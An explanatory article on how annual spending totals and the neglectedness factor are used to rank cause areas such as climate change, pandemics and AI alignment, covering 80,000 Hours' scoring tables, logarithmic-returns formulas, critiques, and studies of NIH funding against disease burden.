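# Using annual spending totals to compare cause areas in research funding

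## What a spending comparison is and where it came from

A spending comparison ranks problems by how much money already goes to each in a year. Funders, researchers and career advisers use such comparisons to choose between fields as different as climate change, nuclear security, pandemic prevention and the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that an extra dollar usually does more where less has been spent. Most of the vocabulary used in these comparisons comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

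80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, publishes one of the best-known rankings of cause areas. Its current career guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, argues that engineered pandemics could do more damage than climate change and are far more neglected, since climate change receives over ten times as much investment. A chart in the guide puts yearly spending at $100 billion for climate change, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion for AI alignment and control, the work of making AI systems act as intended and limiting the damage if they do not. 80,000 Hours offers these figures as orders of magnitude. It counts only government and grant money, which leaves out more than $1 trillion of climate finance, and it uses upper estimates for pandemics and AI. It also says that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control. Partly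 because of such numbers, it ranks loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics at the top, nearly tied, with climate change in a second group.

### Cause areas and the three factors

Each entry in such a ranking is a cause area, meaning a problem or group of related problems that the person ranking treats as one candidate for money or work. GiveWell (2013), an American charity evaluator, gave a practical test for separating causes, which is that people working on the same cause tend to deal with each other and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge.

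80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that in June 2025 the organisation merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict and gave AI-enabled power grabs an entry separate from AI systems with goals of their own. It also dropped global priorities research, the study of which problems deserve attention, because it saw this as a way of working on other problems. These edits moved no money, but a spending total for nuclear weapons no longer matched an entry on the list.

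The ranking uses three factors. Scale, sometimes called importance, is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources spent on it would be expected to solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now. Its usual measure is the spending total, the amount of money going to the field in one year under a stated definition of the field and of whose money counts.

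No single factor is enough to choose a cause. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013) gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would be worth a fortune but which nobody can build, so its scale doesn't matter. Its example of crowding is pushing a paramedic aside to perform CPR yourself, which achieves nothing, however important the CPR is.

Scale and neglectedness also have to be considered together. *Strategic Cause Selection*, a page dated November 2025 from the large American grantmaker Coefficient Giving, compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths and gets roughly 100 times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death. A dollar spent on tuberculosis research would not necessarily do twelve times as much good as one spent on cancer research,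 because research may make progress more easily on one disease than the other.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

Evidence about a field often describes its average value, which is total results divided by total cost. Someone deciding where to send money needs the marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do. 80,000 Hours illustrated the difference with malaria nets. The first nets go to the places with the most malaria, later ones go to people at lower risk, and once almost everyone has a net, buying more is useless.

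The average cost of preventing a death can be much lower than the cost of preventing one more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first $10 million spent on nets prevents 2,500 deaths, the second $10 million prevents 500, and the third prevents 100. After $20 million, the programme has prevented 3,000 deaths at an average of about $6,700 each. A donor who relied on that average would badly overestimate the effect of the third $10 million, which prevents deaths at $100,000 each.

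Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed that in a research field with many separate problems, each doubling of resources tends to yield about the same amount of progress, a pattern called logarithmic returns. If this holds, and two fields are equal in scale and tractability but one has a hundredth of the other's resources, the next dollar achieves about 100 times as much in the field with less. 80,000 Hours reasons this way when it compares AI risk with global health, then adjusts for AI risk being less tractable.

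80,000 Hours also used marginal reasoning when it moved climate change out of its top group of problems in 2024. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* cites an estimate of global climate finance that had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion a year to $1.265 trillion. All else being equal, 80,000 Hours wrote, the 100,000th person to work on an issue is likely to have less effect than the 100th. Its other reasons included falling projections of warming and a lower risk of human extinction from climate change than from AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

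The same page says that climate change needs more money, and it cites a call from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, for three to six times the current level. That claim is about whether the world's total spending is enough, so it does not contradict a marginal ranking, which concerns one more person or one more dollar given what everybody else is already doing.

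### From a foundation's choice to a formula

The framework began as a criticism of how foundations choose causes. In *Strategic cause selection* (2012), the charity evaluator GiveWell described how this usually happens. A philanthropist chooses broad areas "from the heart", and staff then consult experts, write a strategy and look for grantees. GiveWell guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from the initial choice of areas, which they examine least.

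GiveWell's first list of criteria for a good cause had four entries, and none was a sum of money. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be. The people affected should be unable to get the change through markets, politics or local giving. Few strong philanthropists should already be working on the problem, and those who are should be getting good results. GiveWell knew that the last two criteria were in tension. It had heard of a philanthropist who avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding the best opportunities there, and it thought the argument was partly valid.

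A year later Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, made the cause the unit of analysis for the GiveWell Labs project, in place of the charity or the project. His post *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* explains why. When GiveWell tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, whose work it already knew well, it had to survey who else was funding the area before it could get even a basic sense of the organisation's situation. It then planned to ask of every cause what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. It expected to spend about 20 hours on a shallow look and about three months on a deeper one.

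In December 2013, 80,000 Hours adopted the criteria under the names "important", "tractable" and "uncrowded", which it took from GiveWell Labs. At the time, "tractable" meant that there were definite interventions with strong evidence behind them. 80,000 Hours advised against starting with a numerical estimate, because there was very little data for comparing the value of extra resources across causes. It also warned, based on GiveWell's experience, that causes that look uncrowded from outside often turn out to be much less promising on closer inspection.

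Karnofsky was no more confident in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014). He thought his team could tell apart enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant policy areas, but was unsure even of that. He treated crowdedness as several questions. A policy area may get a great deal of attention or interest-group money but little from philanthropy, or have plenty of academic research but few think tanks. He looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the others, and did not multiply the criteria together.

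The numbers arrived by another route. Cotton-Barratt was trying to value research on problems whose difficulty nobody knows, such as nuclear fusion, and in December 2014 he published *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. If a problem is soluble, somebody will probably solve it eventually, so an extra dollar mainly buys an earlier solution. Where a field spends $5 billion a year, another $5 billion brings the solution forward by about a year, and another dollar by one five-billionth of a year. This is how annual spending gets into the arithmetic. Cotton-Barratt then added up the gains over all the years in which a solution might come, assuming that funding grows at a steady rate and that other funders do not react to the extra dollar. The result is approximately

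value of an extra dollar = (B × p) / (R × ln(y/z))

In the formula, B is the yearly benefit of having the solution, R is current annual spending, z is everything spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches y. For fusion he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the formula gives $22 of benefit for each dollar spent.

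The terms matched the informal framework, though he had not set out to reproduce it. B is scale, 1/R is neglectedness, and the rest is tractability. He took the match as some evidence that the informal version was sound.

An error in annual spending changes the estimate by the same factor, but the logarithm shrinks the effect of most errors about difficulty. If fusion needed 10,000 times the spending to date instead of 100 times, the estimate would fall only from $22 to about $11. If annual spending were ten times his guess, the estimate would fall to about $2. The logarithm doesn't offer this protection when a problem is impossible or far out of reach for now.

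80,000 Hours published its own quantitative version in 2016, a scored list in which every two points stood for a factor of ten. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI risk came out over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. Two years earlier, Karnofsky had been hesitant about three coarse grades.

The 2017 revision gave tractability its present definition, which is based on a doubling of resources, so that multiplying the factors gives the good done per extra dollar. It also restricted neglectedness to resources that people intentionally commit to solving the problem, because counting accidental help had proved impractical. Objections soon followed. In November 2017, a writer using the name Arepo published the essay *Against neglectedness*, which accused the movement of prizing neglectedness with very little justification.

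Later versions have loosened the link between low spending and high priority. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with a factor they call leverage. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, leverage also covers problems where returns stay constant or rise as money comes in. Coefficient Giving, the successor to GiveWell Labs, now gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability. It will fund work in a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

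### Who uses the rankings

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, posed the problem for a society deciding how much to put into medical or fusion research and for a donor comparing research projects with direct aid. Career advisers have since added a third user, the person choosing what to work on, and the three need different spending totals.

The most useful total for a donor choosing a field is what other donors give, because philanthropy can pay for things that governments and companies will not. Coefficient Giving used this kind of total to argue for its fund against lead poisoning. Lead causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but received only about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding, while several diseases with a similar burden received a hundred times more. The fund launched in 2024 and deployed $42 million in its first year. That spending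 alone made the old total too low by a factor of three or more.

A comparison can change enormously when it counts all spending instead of only philanthropic spending. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending at $6–10 billion a year for climate change and $1 billion for pandemic prevention, so climate change receives six to ten times as much. It puts total climate finance at about $1.6 trillion and total spending against worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. Climate change receives more money by either measure, but a donor who mistook the second ratio for the philanthropic one would overestimate the philanthropic ratio at least sixteenfold.

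A research funder dividing a budget needs figures for research spending alone, excluding the cost of treatment, equipment and construction. If it is also the only funder of a problem, annual spending may be the wrong measure. In Cotton-Barratt's model for a sole funder, the value of more research depends on everything spent so far. Suppose two fields each spend $1 billion a year. If spending has always grown by 5% a year in one and 50% a year in the other, the first has spent about $21 billion to date and the second about $3 billion. The faster-growing field has probably had far less of its easy work done. A sole funder should continue until cumulative spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit of a solution, assuming a real interest rate of 3% and at least an even chance of a solution within a thousand times the research done so far.

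For someone choosing a career, a count of people is often more useful than a count of dollars. 80,000 Hours observed in 2013 that the best openings for money and for people will generally differ. A dollar buys the same things whoever spends it, but people have different skills, so the best cause for one person may not be the best for another. Its current guide therefore compares the roughly 1,000 researchers on AI alignment and control with the millions of people who work on climate change or global health, and finds only tens of people focused on how AI might concentrate power. 80,000 Hours also considers a person's existing skills alongside how few people work in a field, and advises a great economist to look for a way to apply economics to a pressing problem before thinking of retraining as a biologist.

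## Turning a spending total into a score

To use a spending total in a ranking, someone has to combine it with estimates of scale and tractability. The quantitative framework does this with three ratios, which the reference entry *ITN framework* sets out:

- scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

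Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value.

The spending total is used only in the third ratio. An extra $200,000 is a 1% increase for a field that receives $20 million a year, but a 0.01% increase for one that receives $2 billion. Neglectedness is therefore a constant divided by current spending.

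The cancelling works for any problem, whether or not low spending is a good sign. We can use the total to learn about marginal value only if we also make an assumption about how progress depends on spending.

### Why the next dollar is worth scale × a / R

The usual assumption is logarithmic returns. Let R be current spending, and let the share of the problem solved be a·ln(R) plus a constant, where a is larger for easier problems. The slope of that curve is a/R, so

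value of the next dollar = scale × a / R

Doubling spending from R to 2R solves a·ln(2R) − a·ln(R) = a·ln 2, or about 0.69a. This doesn't depend on R, so a doubling solves the same share of the problem at any level of spending. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, reach the same result and describe a as reflecting the overall difficulty of the problem. Because a stays fixed while each additional dollar achieves less, someone can rate tractability separately from spending.

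Here is the calculation for two fields with invented numbers.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life gained each year if the problem were solved | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share of the problem solved by a doubling | 5% | 10% |
| Annual spending | $20 million | $2 billion |
| a (share solved by a doubling, divided by 0.69) | 0.072 | 0.144 |
| Healthy years gained per extra dollar | 0.0036 | 0.00072 |
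| Cost of one more healthy year | about $280 | about $1,390 |

Field A is a tenth of the size of field B and half as tractable, but it has a hundredth of the money, so its next dollar does five times as much good as field B's. That advantage shrinks as field A receives more money, and disappears once it receives $100 million a year. A donor with $1 million can ignore this decline, but it matters to one with $200 million.

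The formula doesn't specify whether R is this year's spending or all spending so far. MacAskill and colleagues' derivation uses the work already done, whereas rankings normally use annual spending. The choice matters when fields have grown at different rates, as with the two $1 billion fields described earlier. If two fields have grown at the same steady rate, past spending is the same multiple of annual spending in both, so either measure gives the same comparison.

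Cotton-Barratt gave one reason to expect the chance of solving a problem to rise with the logarithm of effort when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If people are unsure even of the order of magnitude of the work required, each doubling of effort has a similar chance of being the one that succeeds. As a rough test of that uncertainty, he suggested that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. If 30% is spread evenly over the doublings in a tenfold range, each doubling gets about 9%.

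Cotton-Barratt's argument for whole research fields assumes many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, with a similar number at each order of magnitude and no link between difficulty and benefit. Solving the problems at each order of magnitude then takes about ten times as much work as solving those at the one below, and brings the same benefit. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and the easiest takes one unit of work. If researchers solve them in order, the first 200 units of work solve 49 problems. Doubling the total to 400 units solves 13 more, and doubling it again to 800 solves another 14.

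The logarithmic pattern is weaker if researchers work on every problem at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, instead of the 2 that a logarithm would give. With 200 problems instead of 100, it falls by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt expected the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field. Whether real fields behave this way is an empirical question.

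### 80,000 Hours' scoring table

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. People can then add scores instead of multiplying the factors. This is its table for neglectedness:

| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
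| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

The spending column is equivalent to

score = 22 − 2·log10(annual spending in dollars)

A field with $40 million a year scores 6.8. Doubling a total lowers its score by 0.6, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the ranking very little. The choice of what to count can matter much more. 80,000 Hours uses $100 billion for climate change in its career guide, which gives a score of 0. Its figure for all climate finance is $1.6 trillion, which gives −2.4, below the lowest score in the table.

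In each row, one full-time worker counts the same as $100,000 a year or 1,000 active supporters. Fields don't always fit that ratio, so the columns can give different scores. AI alignment and control scores 6 for its roughly 1,000 researchers but 4 for the career guide's spending figure of $1 billion. 80,000 Hours tells readers to use the lowest score in such cases, because that column shows where most of the resources are.

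The page's example of this rule contains a mistake. It gives a score of 4 to a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, but $10 billion scores 2 in the table. Anyone who copied the example would treat the field as ten times more neglected than the table implies. The table is the better guide because all its rows fit one formula.

80,000 Hours also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, so in practice few problems can score above 10. This deals with the difficulty, raised in *Against neglectedness*, that the ratios involve dividing by zero when nobody works on a problem.

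Scale and tractability have their own tables. Saving 1 million years of healthy life each year scores 8 for scale, and saving 10 million scores 10. For tractability, a problem scores 8 if doubling direct effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, and 4 if it would solve 1%. Field A in the example above scores 8 for scale, 5.4 for tractability and 7.4 for neglectedness, a total of 20.8. Field B scores 10, 6 and 3.4, a total of 19.4. The gap of 1.4 points corresponds to the same fivefold advantage as before.

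According to 80,000 Hours, a total score of 20 means that one extra worker saves about 100 healthy years a year, so a total score of 20.8 means about 250. The formula scale × a / R gives about 360 for the same $100,000. The two results differ by a factor of ln 2 because the scores use the share of the problem that doubling spending would solve, while the formula uses the slope at the current level of spending. This factor cancels in comparisons between two fields, which are the only use 80,000 Hours recommends for the scores.

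The ambiguity in the word "problem" is less harmless. 80,000 Hours defines tractability in one place as the share of the whole problem that doubling resources would solve, and in another as the share of what remains. If the work is 90% done, solving 10% of what remains solves only 1% of the whole, which changes the score by two points. Either definition works if scale is defined the same way, for the whole problem or for what remains.

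### When returns are not logarithmic

The scoring table assumes that the value of the next dollar falls in exact proportion to spending. A more general curve is

value of the next dollar = k / R^η

where k is a constant and η (the Greek letter eta) sets how fast returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1. When η is 0, every dollar does the same amount of good. The table shows how much more the next dollar achieves in the field with less money, if two fields have the same k and η and differ only in spending.

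| η | Advantage from a 100-fold spending gap | Advantage from a 10,000-fold spending gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.375 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0 (constant returns) | none | none |

A tenfold gap in spending is worth 2η points. The 80,000 Hours table always gives it two points, which is twice the correct number when η = 0.5. Because the points are logarithmic, the resulting error grows with the gap, from a factor of 10 for a 100-fold gap to a factor of 100 for a 10,000-fold gap.

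*Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this curve from the spread of opportunities in a field, assuming that funders take the best ones first. If each tenfold increase in a funder's standard for good done per dollar reduces the amount it can spend at that standard to a tenth, η is 1. If the amount falls to a hundredth, because outstanding opportunities are much scarcer, η is 0.5.

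The same post reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used η = 0.375 to model the returns to GiveWell's grants, but tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. If one cause receives 100 times as much funding as another, the less-funded cause has about a sixfold advantage under the first assumption and a 100-fold advantage under the second.

The three ratios still hold with a different η, but the tractability and neglectedness scores become linked. When η is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of spending, so a field with 10,000 times the money would solve 100 times as much with its next doubling. Someone who measured this would give the richer field four more points for tractability and eight fewer for neglectedness. The poorer field would come out four points ahead, which correctly represents its 100-fold advantage. It would be a mistake to assume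 that the two fields are about equally tractable and let the neglectedness score decide between them.

MacAskill and colleagues also point out that under constant returns, tractability as measured by the effect of doubling the work rises with the amount of work already done, which they find counterintuitive. Their alternative factor, leverage, divides progress per dollar at the current margin by average progress per dollar over the whole problem. If a problem costs $1 billion to solve, each $1 million solves 0.1% of it on average. If the next $1 million would solve 0.5%, leverage is 5. Under constant returns, leverage is 1 regardless of how much people have already spent.

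The drawback of leverage is that it requires an estimate of the total cost of solving the problem. That estimate may be easy to find for a disease with a known treatment, but for an open research question it is often harder to guess than the effect of doubling the spending.

### Fields that are too neglected

On all the curves so far, the first dollars do at least as much good as later ones, but in some new fields they do less. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) discusses animal welfare issues that almost nobody works on, such as the use of small fish as bait and the feeding of rodents to pet snakes. Anyone who starts work on them has to build knowledge from scratch, hire beginners, and interest donors in a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to support suicide hotlines can fund an organisation that already runs one.

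The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose that work in a field achieves nothing until the field has $5 million a year, and that returns are logarithmic after that. One such field has $1 million a year and another, otherwise identical, has $10 million. They score 10 and 8 in the table, which implies that the next dollar is ten times as valuable in the smaller field, even though it would achieve nothing there.

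The better choice depends on how much the donor can give. The donor achieves more in the larger field with less than $8 million a year, but the smaller field is better with more than that, because it is enough to pay the set-up costs and fund the easiest work. For this reason, a reader of the post suggested measuring neglectedness against an investment of a stated size.

People disagree about how common such thresholds are. Caspar Oesterheld, quoted in a comment on *A cause can be too neglected*, thinks many interventions have increasing returns at first because of learning, economies of scale and specialisation. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales within a problem area, but it is unsure because early work has the added benefit of showing whether a problem is worth pursuing. It expects increasing returns to be more common within single organisations.

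Early work can also attract later funding, which might restore something like logarithmic returns on average. This argument is weakest when the later funding would come anyway, as in one commenter's example of COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably improved the chance of vaccinating billions of people, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

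### Does the score need spending at all?

Because the ratios cancel, critics have asked what neglectedness adds. *Against neglectedness* argues that the three-factor formula is only a more complicated way of writing "good done per extra person or dollar". By the same algebra, one could divide and multiply by any unrelated nonzero number without changing the result.

A related objection is based on defining tractability instead as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. Multiplying that share by scale already gives the value of an extra dollar. Spending is then only one influence on tractability, alongside others such as political opposition and how many people have to cooperate.

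The algebra is correct, but the longer calculation is unnecessary where good evidence exists on what the next dollar would achieve. A charity that knows what it costs to prevent one more death with malaria nets doesn't need to know the world's total spending on malaria. 80,000 Hours accepts this and offers its framework for work where such estimates are very hard to make, including original research and political advocacy. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, says Open Philanthropy uses the criteria in the same way, as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

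A spending total can help when an expert has no idea what $1 million would achieve in a young research field but can guess what would happen if the field doubled in size. Analysts can use the total to convert that guess into a value per dollar. The accuracy of the result depends on the guess and on the assumed curve relating spending to results.

Someone who rates tractability per dollar and then adds a neglectedness score counts low spending twice. In the worked example, a dollar solves 50 times as large a share of the problem in field A as in field B. Field A's problem is a tenth as large, so its correct advantage is fivefold. Multiplying again by the 100-fold gap in spending would wrongly make the advantage 500-fold.

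### The slope of returns

*Against neglectedness* also argues that the framework relies on diminishing returns but ignores how fast they diminish. A huge problem has more easy work in it than a small one. The essay argues that returns should diminish much more slowly in building a robust system of global governance than in eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, because global governance has much more work to be done.

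The logarithmic formula accounts for a field's size if the score for scale covers the same work as the spending total. Suppose one field has ten times as many problems as another at every level of difficulty, and the problems are equally valuable. Solving everything in the larger field is then worth ten times as much. If the larger field also has ten times the spending, the formula gives the next dollar the same value in both fields.

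The objection holds for differences in η, which the formula does not account for. *Against neglectedness* proposes estimating each field's curve by comparing progress with resources at several points in the field's history. This would be better than assuming η = 1 everywhere, but it requires a measure of progress and a record of spending, and many fields have neither.

The essay adds that work on some problems, such as developing a vaccine, brings almost no benefit until the last piece is in place. If the amount of work left is known, every part of it is equally necessary, and past spending is no reason to avoid the problem. If it is unknown, Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty applies again, and the expected return on each doubling may still be roughly constant.

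80,000 Hours staff replied in the comments that they had thought about many of these issues when designing the framework. They thought such corrections would probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order. They also pointed out that personal fit can be worth a factor of 100 in the framework.

One reply suggested combining money and people into "effective resources", the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If progress is logarithmic in that quantity, the value of one more researcher depends only on how many researchers the field already has, regardless of its funding. This is another reason to count people when choosing a career.

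### Spending compared with need

Climate advocates often object that a ranking should compare spending with what a problem needs. On this view, giving climate change a low score because others already work on it is like discouraging people from enlisting during a war because the army already has soldiers.

If returns were constant, the advocates would be right that a large budget doesn't count against a field. The value of the next dollar would be the value of solving the problem divided by the total cost of solving it, regardless of past spending. Even then, the funding shortfall alone could not rank two problems, because both might need ten times their current budgets while solving one would do 1,000 times as much good as solving the other.

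With logarithmic returns, a large problem can warrant most of the money even when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. A single funder controlling all the money in the worked example, $2.02 billion a year, should move money between the fields until the next dollar does equal good in each. This happens when spending is proportional to scale × a, which gives field B about $1.92 billion and field A about $96 million. Field B should therefore get roughly 95% of the money, but it already has 99%, so a donor with a little extra should give it to field A.

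The need objection therefore matters most for people who influence the whole allocation, such as governments. 80,000 Hours says a large group working together should spread across several problems and ask what the ideal distribution of people would be.

Checking spending against need is also useful when the total is small. A problem that costs $10 million a year to solve completely, and already receives $10 million, still scores 8 for neglectedness, even though more money wouldn't help solve it.

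### How much tractability can vary

Scale and spending can differ enormously between fields, so a ranking often depends on whether differences in tractability are large enough to cancel them out. Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that they usually are not. He imagines Amy saying that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B, and Bernard replying that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B should still get a third as much money as A. Kwa thinks Bernard's claim is much stronger than Bernard realises.

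The argument starts from a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable gains one percentage point per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems would have a better chance than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he would expect much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproven when he wrote.

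At the other extreme, a single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Such problems are rarely also important and neglected. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a 100-fold range. That range corresponds to scores from 4 to 8 in 80,000 Hours' tractability table, which runs from 0 to 8.

If the argument holds, tractability can offset a spending gap of up to 100-fold but not one of 10,000-fold. The argument requires that returns are roughly logarithmic, that the problem is soluble in theory, and that somebody has a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Kwa also describes a large pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of removal is roughly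 proportional to the amount of trash, so he recommends dropping neglectedness and estimating the share of the problem solved per dollar.

One reader asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. He answered that he was assuming that tractability does not change much with neglectedness, which implied the conclusion. This assumption is doubtful for the most neglected fields. Another reader had investigated adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. People may neglect a field because progress in it is unusually hard, in which case a high neglectedness score is evidence of low tractability.

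More work could also do harm. A commenter pointed out that so little is known about wild animal welfare that it can be hard to tell whether an intervention would help or hurt the animals. If the expected effect of more work could be negative, a range from 1% to 100% does not cover it.

The range can mislead even when a problem looks soluble. *ITN 201* (2025) warns that a particular approach may only be able to solve a small part of a problem, however much money it receives. It gives the example of technical AI alignment research, on the view that no amount of it could almost eliminate the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable. If so, the effect of doubling alignment research can't be judged by the effect of doubling all work on that risk.

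*ITN 201* also shows how to exploit Kwa's 100-fold rule. Someone with a project to vaccinate 100 people could redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in an active war zone whom nobody can reach. The scale of the problem rises about 1,000-fold and spending hardly changes. The share of the problem that doubled spending would solve falls about 1,000-fold, because the money still vaccinates the same people. But someone who applies the rule mechanically will reduce tractability by no more than a factor of 100, so the same project will look ten times better.

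The remedy is to compare problems of similar breadth and to count only the part of each problem that the proposed work could affect. By that standard, *ITN 201* treats malaria and diabetes as a reasonable pair for a quick comparison. It treats broad, speculative areas with much more caution. One example is the allocation of resources in space, where the stakes may be enormous but people today may be unable to affect most of them.

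## Whether low spending predicts high returns

The neglectedness score assumes that the next dollar usually does more good in a field that receives less money. A direct test would require giving extra money to many randomly chosen fields, some poorly funded and some well funded, and comparing the results years later. Existing studies of research funding cover only parts of such a test. Most are about medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, publishes what it spends on each disease.

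### NIH budgets and the burden of disease

Several studies compare NIH spending on a disease with the harm the disease does. They usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined 1996 spending on 29 diseases. DALYs were the best single predictor of spending, but they explained only 39% of the variation between diseases. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia had generous funding relative to every measure of burden used. For some other diseases, whether funding looked generous depended on the measure.

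The match between NIH funding and disease burden has not improved since. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) found that DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding in 2006. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that they explained 29% in 2019, across 46 diseases. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found that no measure of burden explained more than about 5% in 2019, across 26 diseases. Much of that last drop is probably due to method, because Carter and Gevorkian used raw percentages, which let a few very large budgets dominate, while the two earlier papers used logarithms.

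Research spending can be far out of proportion to disease burden. In 2006 NIH spent $2.9 billion on AIDS and $67 million on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. By Gillum and colleagues' figures for burden in North America, that was about $5,000 per DALY for AIDS and about $41 for COPD. If doubling research spending would solve the same share of both problems, the next dollar would do about 120 times as much good on COPD.

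However, none of these studies measured the effect of an additional dollar. Under logarithmic returns, a single funder should spend in proportion to scale × a, so matching budgets to burden is right only if all diseases are equally tractable. Carter and Gevorkian assume equal tractability when they call the weak match inefficient. COPD may need less new research than its burden suggests, because people already know how to prevent much of it. There was reason to spend more on AIDS research than the disease's American burden suggested, because AIDS can spread and does more damage in poorer countries. But Gillum and colleagues found that AIDS received more than even its worldwide burden would predict.

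In the same data, Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease's funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in 2019 funding, while changes in burden had almost no relation to changes in funding (a correlation of 0.08). NIH officials often cite scientific opportunity as a reason for their choices, and *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* lists it among the factors that rule out a one-to-one match between funding and burden. But Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the best opportunities stayed in the same diseases for so long. They suggest that researchers and officials who have built careers around a disease defend its budget. If they are right, many small budgets reflect past allocations and are weak evidence of what a well-informed funder would choose now.

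### What an extra $10 million produces

Comparing the output of well-funded and poorly funded research areas would be misleading, because funders may send money where they already expect a breakthrough. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using the way NIH awards grants. Reviewers rank applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Luck largely decides which applications fall just above or below the cutoff.

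Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. A research area could expect to win money for about half of its applications in that range, but some areas won more and others fewer. The difference served as a nearly random windfall for the area's budget. An area's past and future windfalls did not predict its current funding, whereas they would have if the windfalls had gone to fashionable subjects.

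The study covered 14,085 research areas, each consisting of one disease studied with one scientific approach in one year. Average funding was about $41 million per area. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, after accounting for any cuts companies made to their own research in response to public funding. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to more than five patents.

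Comparing what extra money produces with what the average dollar produces is one way to test for diminishing returns. The areas produced about 3.2 patents citing NIH-funded research for every $10 million they received, while the random extra funding produced about 2.3 per $10 million. The extra money was therefore roughly 70% as productive as the average. This suggests mildly diminishing returns, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

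The main estimates also give one average slope for all areas, which can't show whether the slope is steeper in areas with less money, as the neglectedness score requires. And they don't show what happens when money reaches a field with few researchers, because every windfall went to applications that scientists had already written and reviewers had already ranked.

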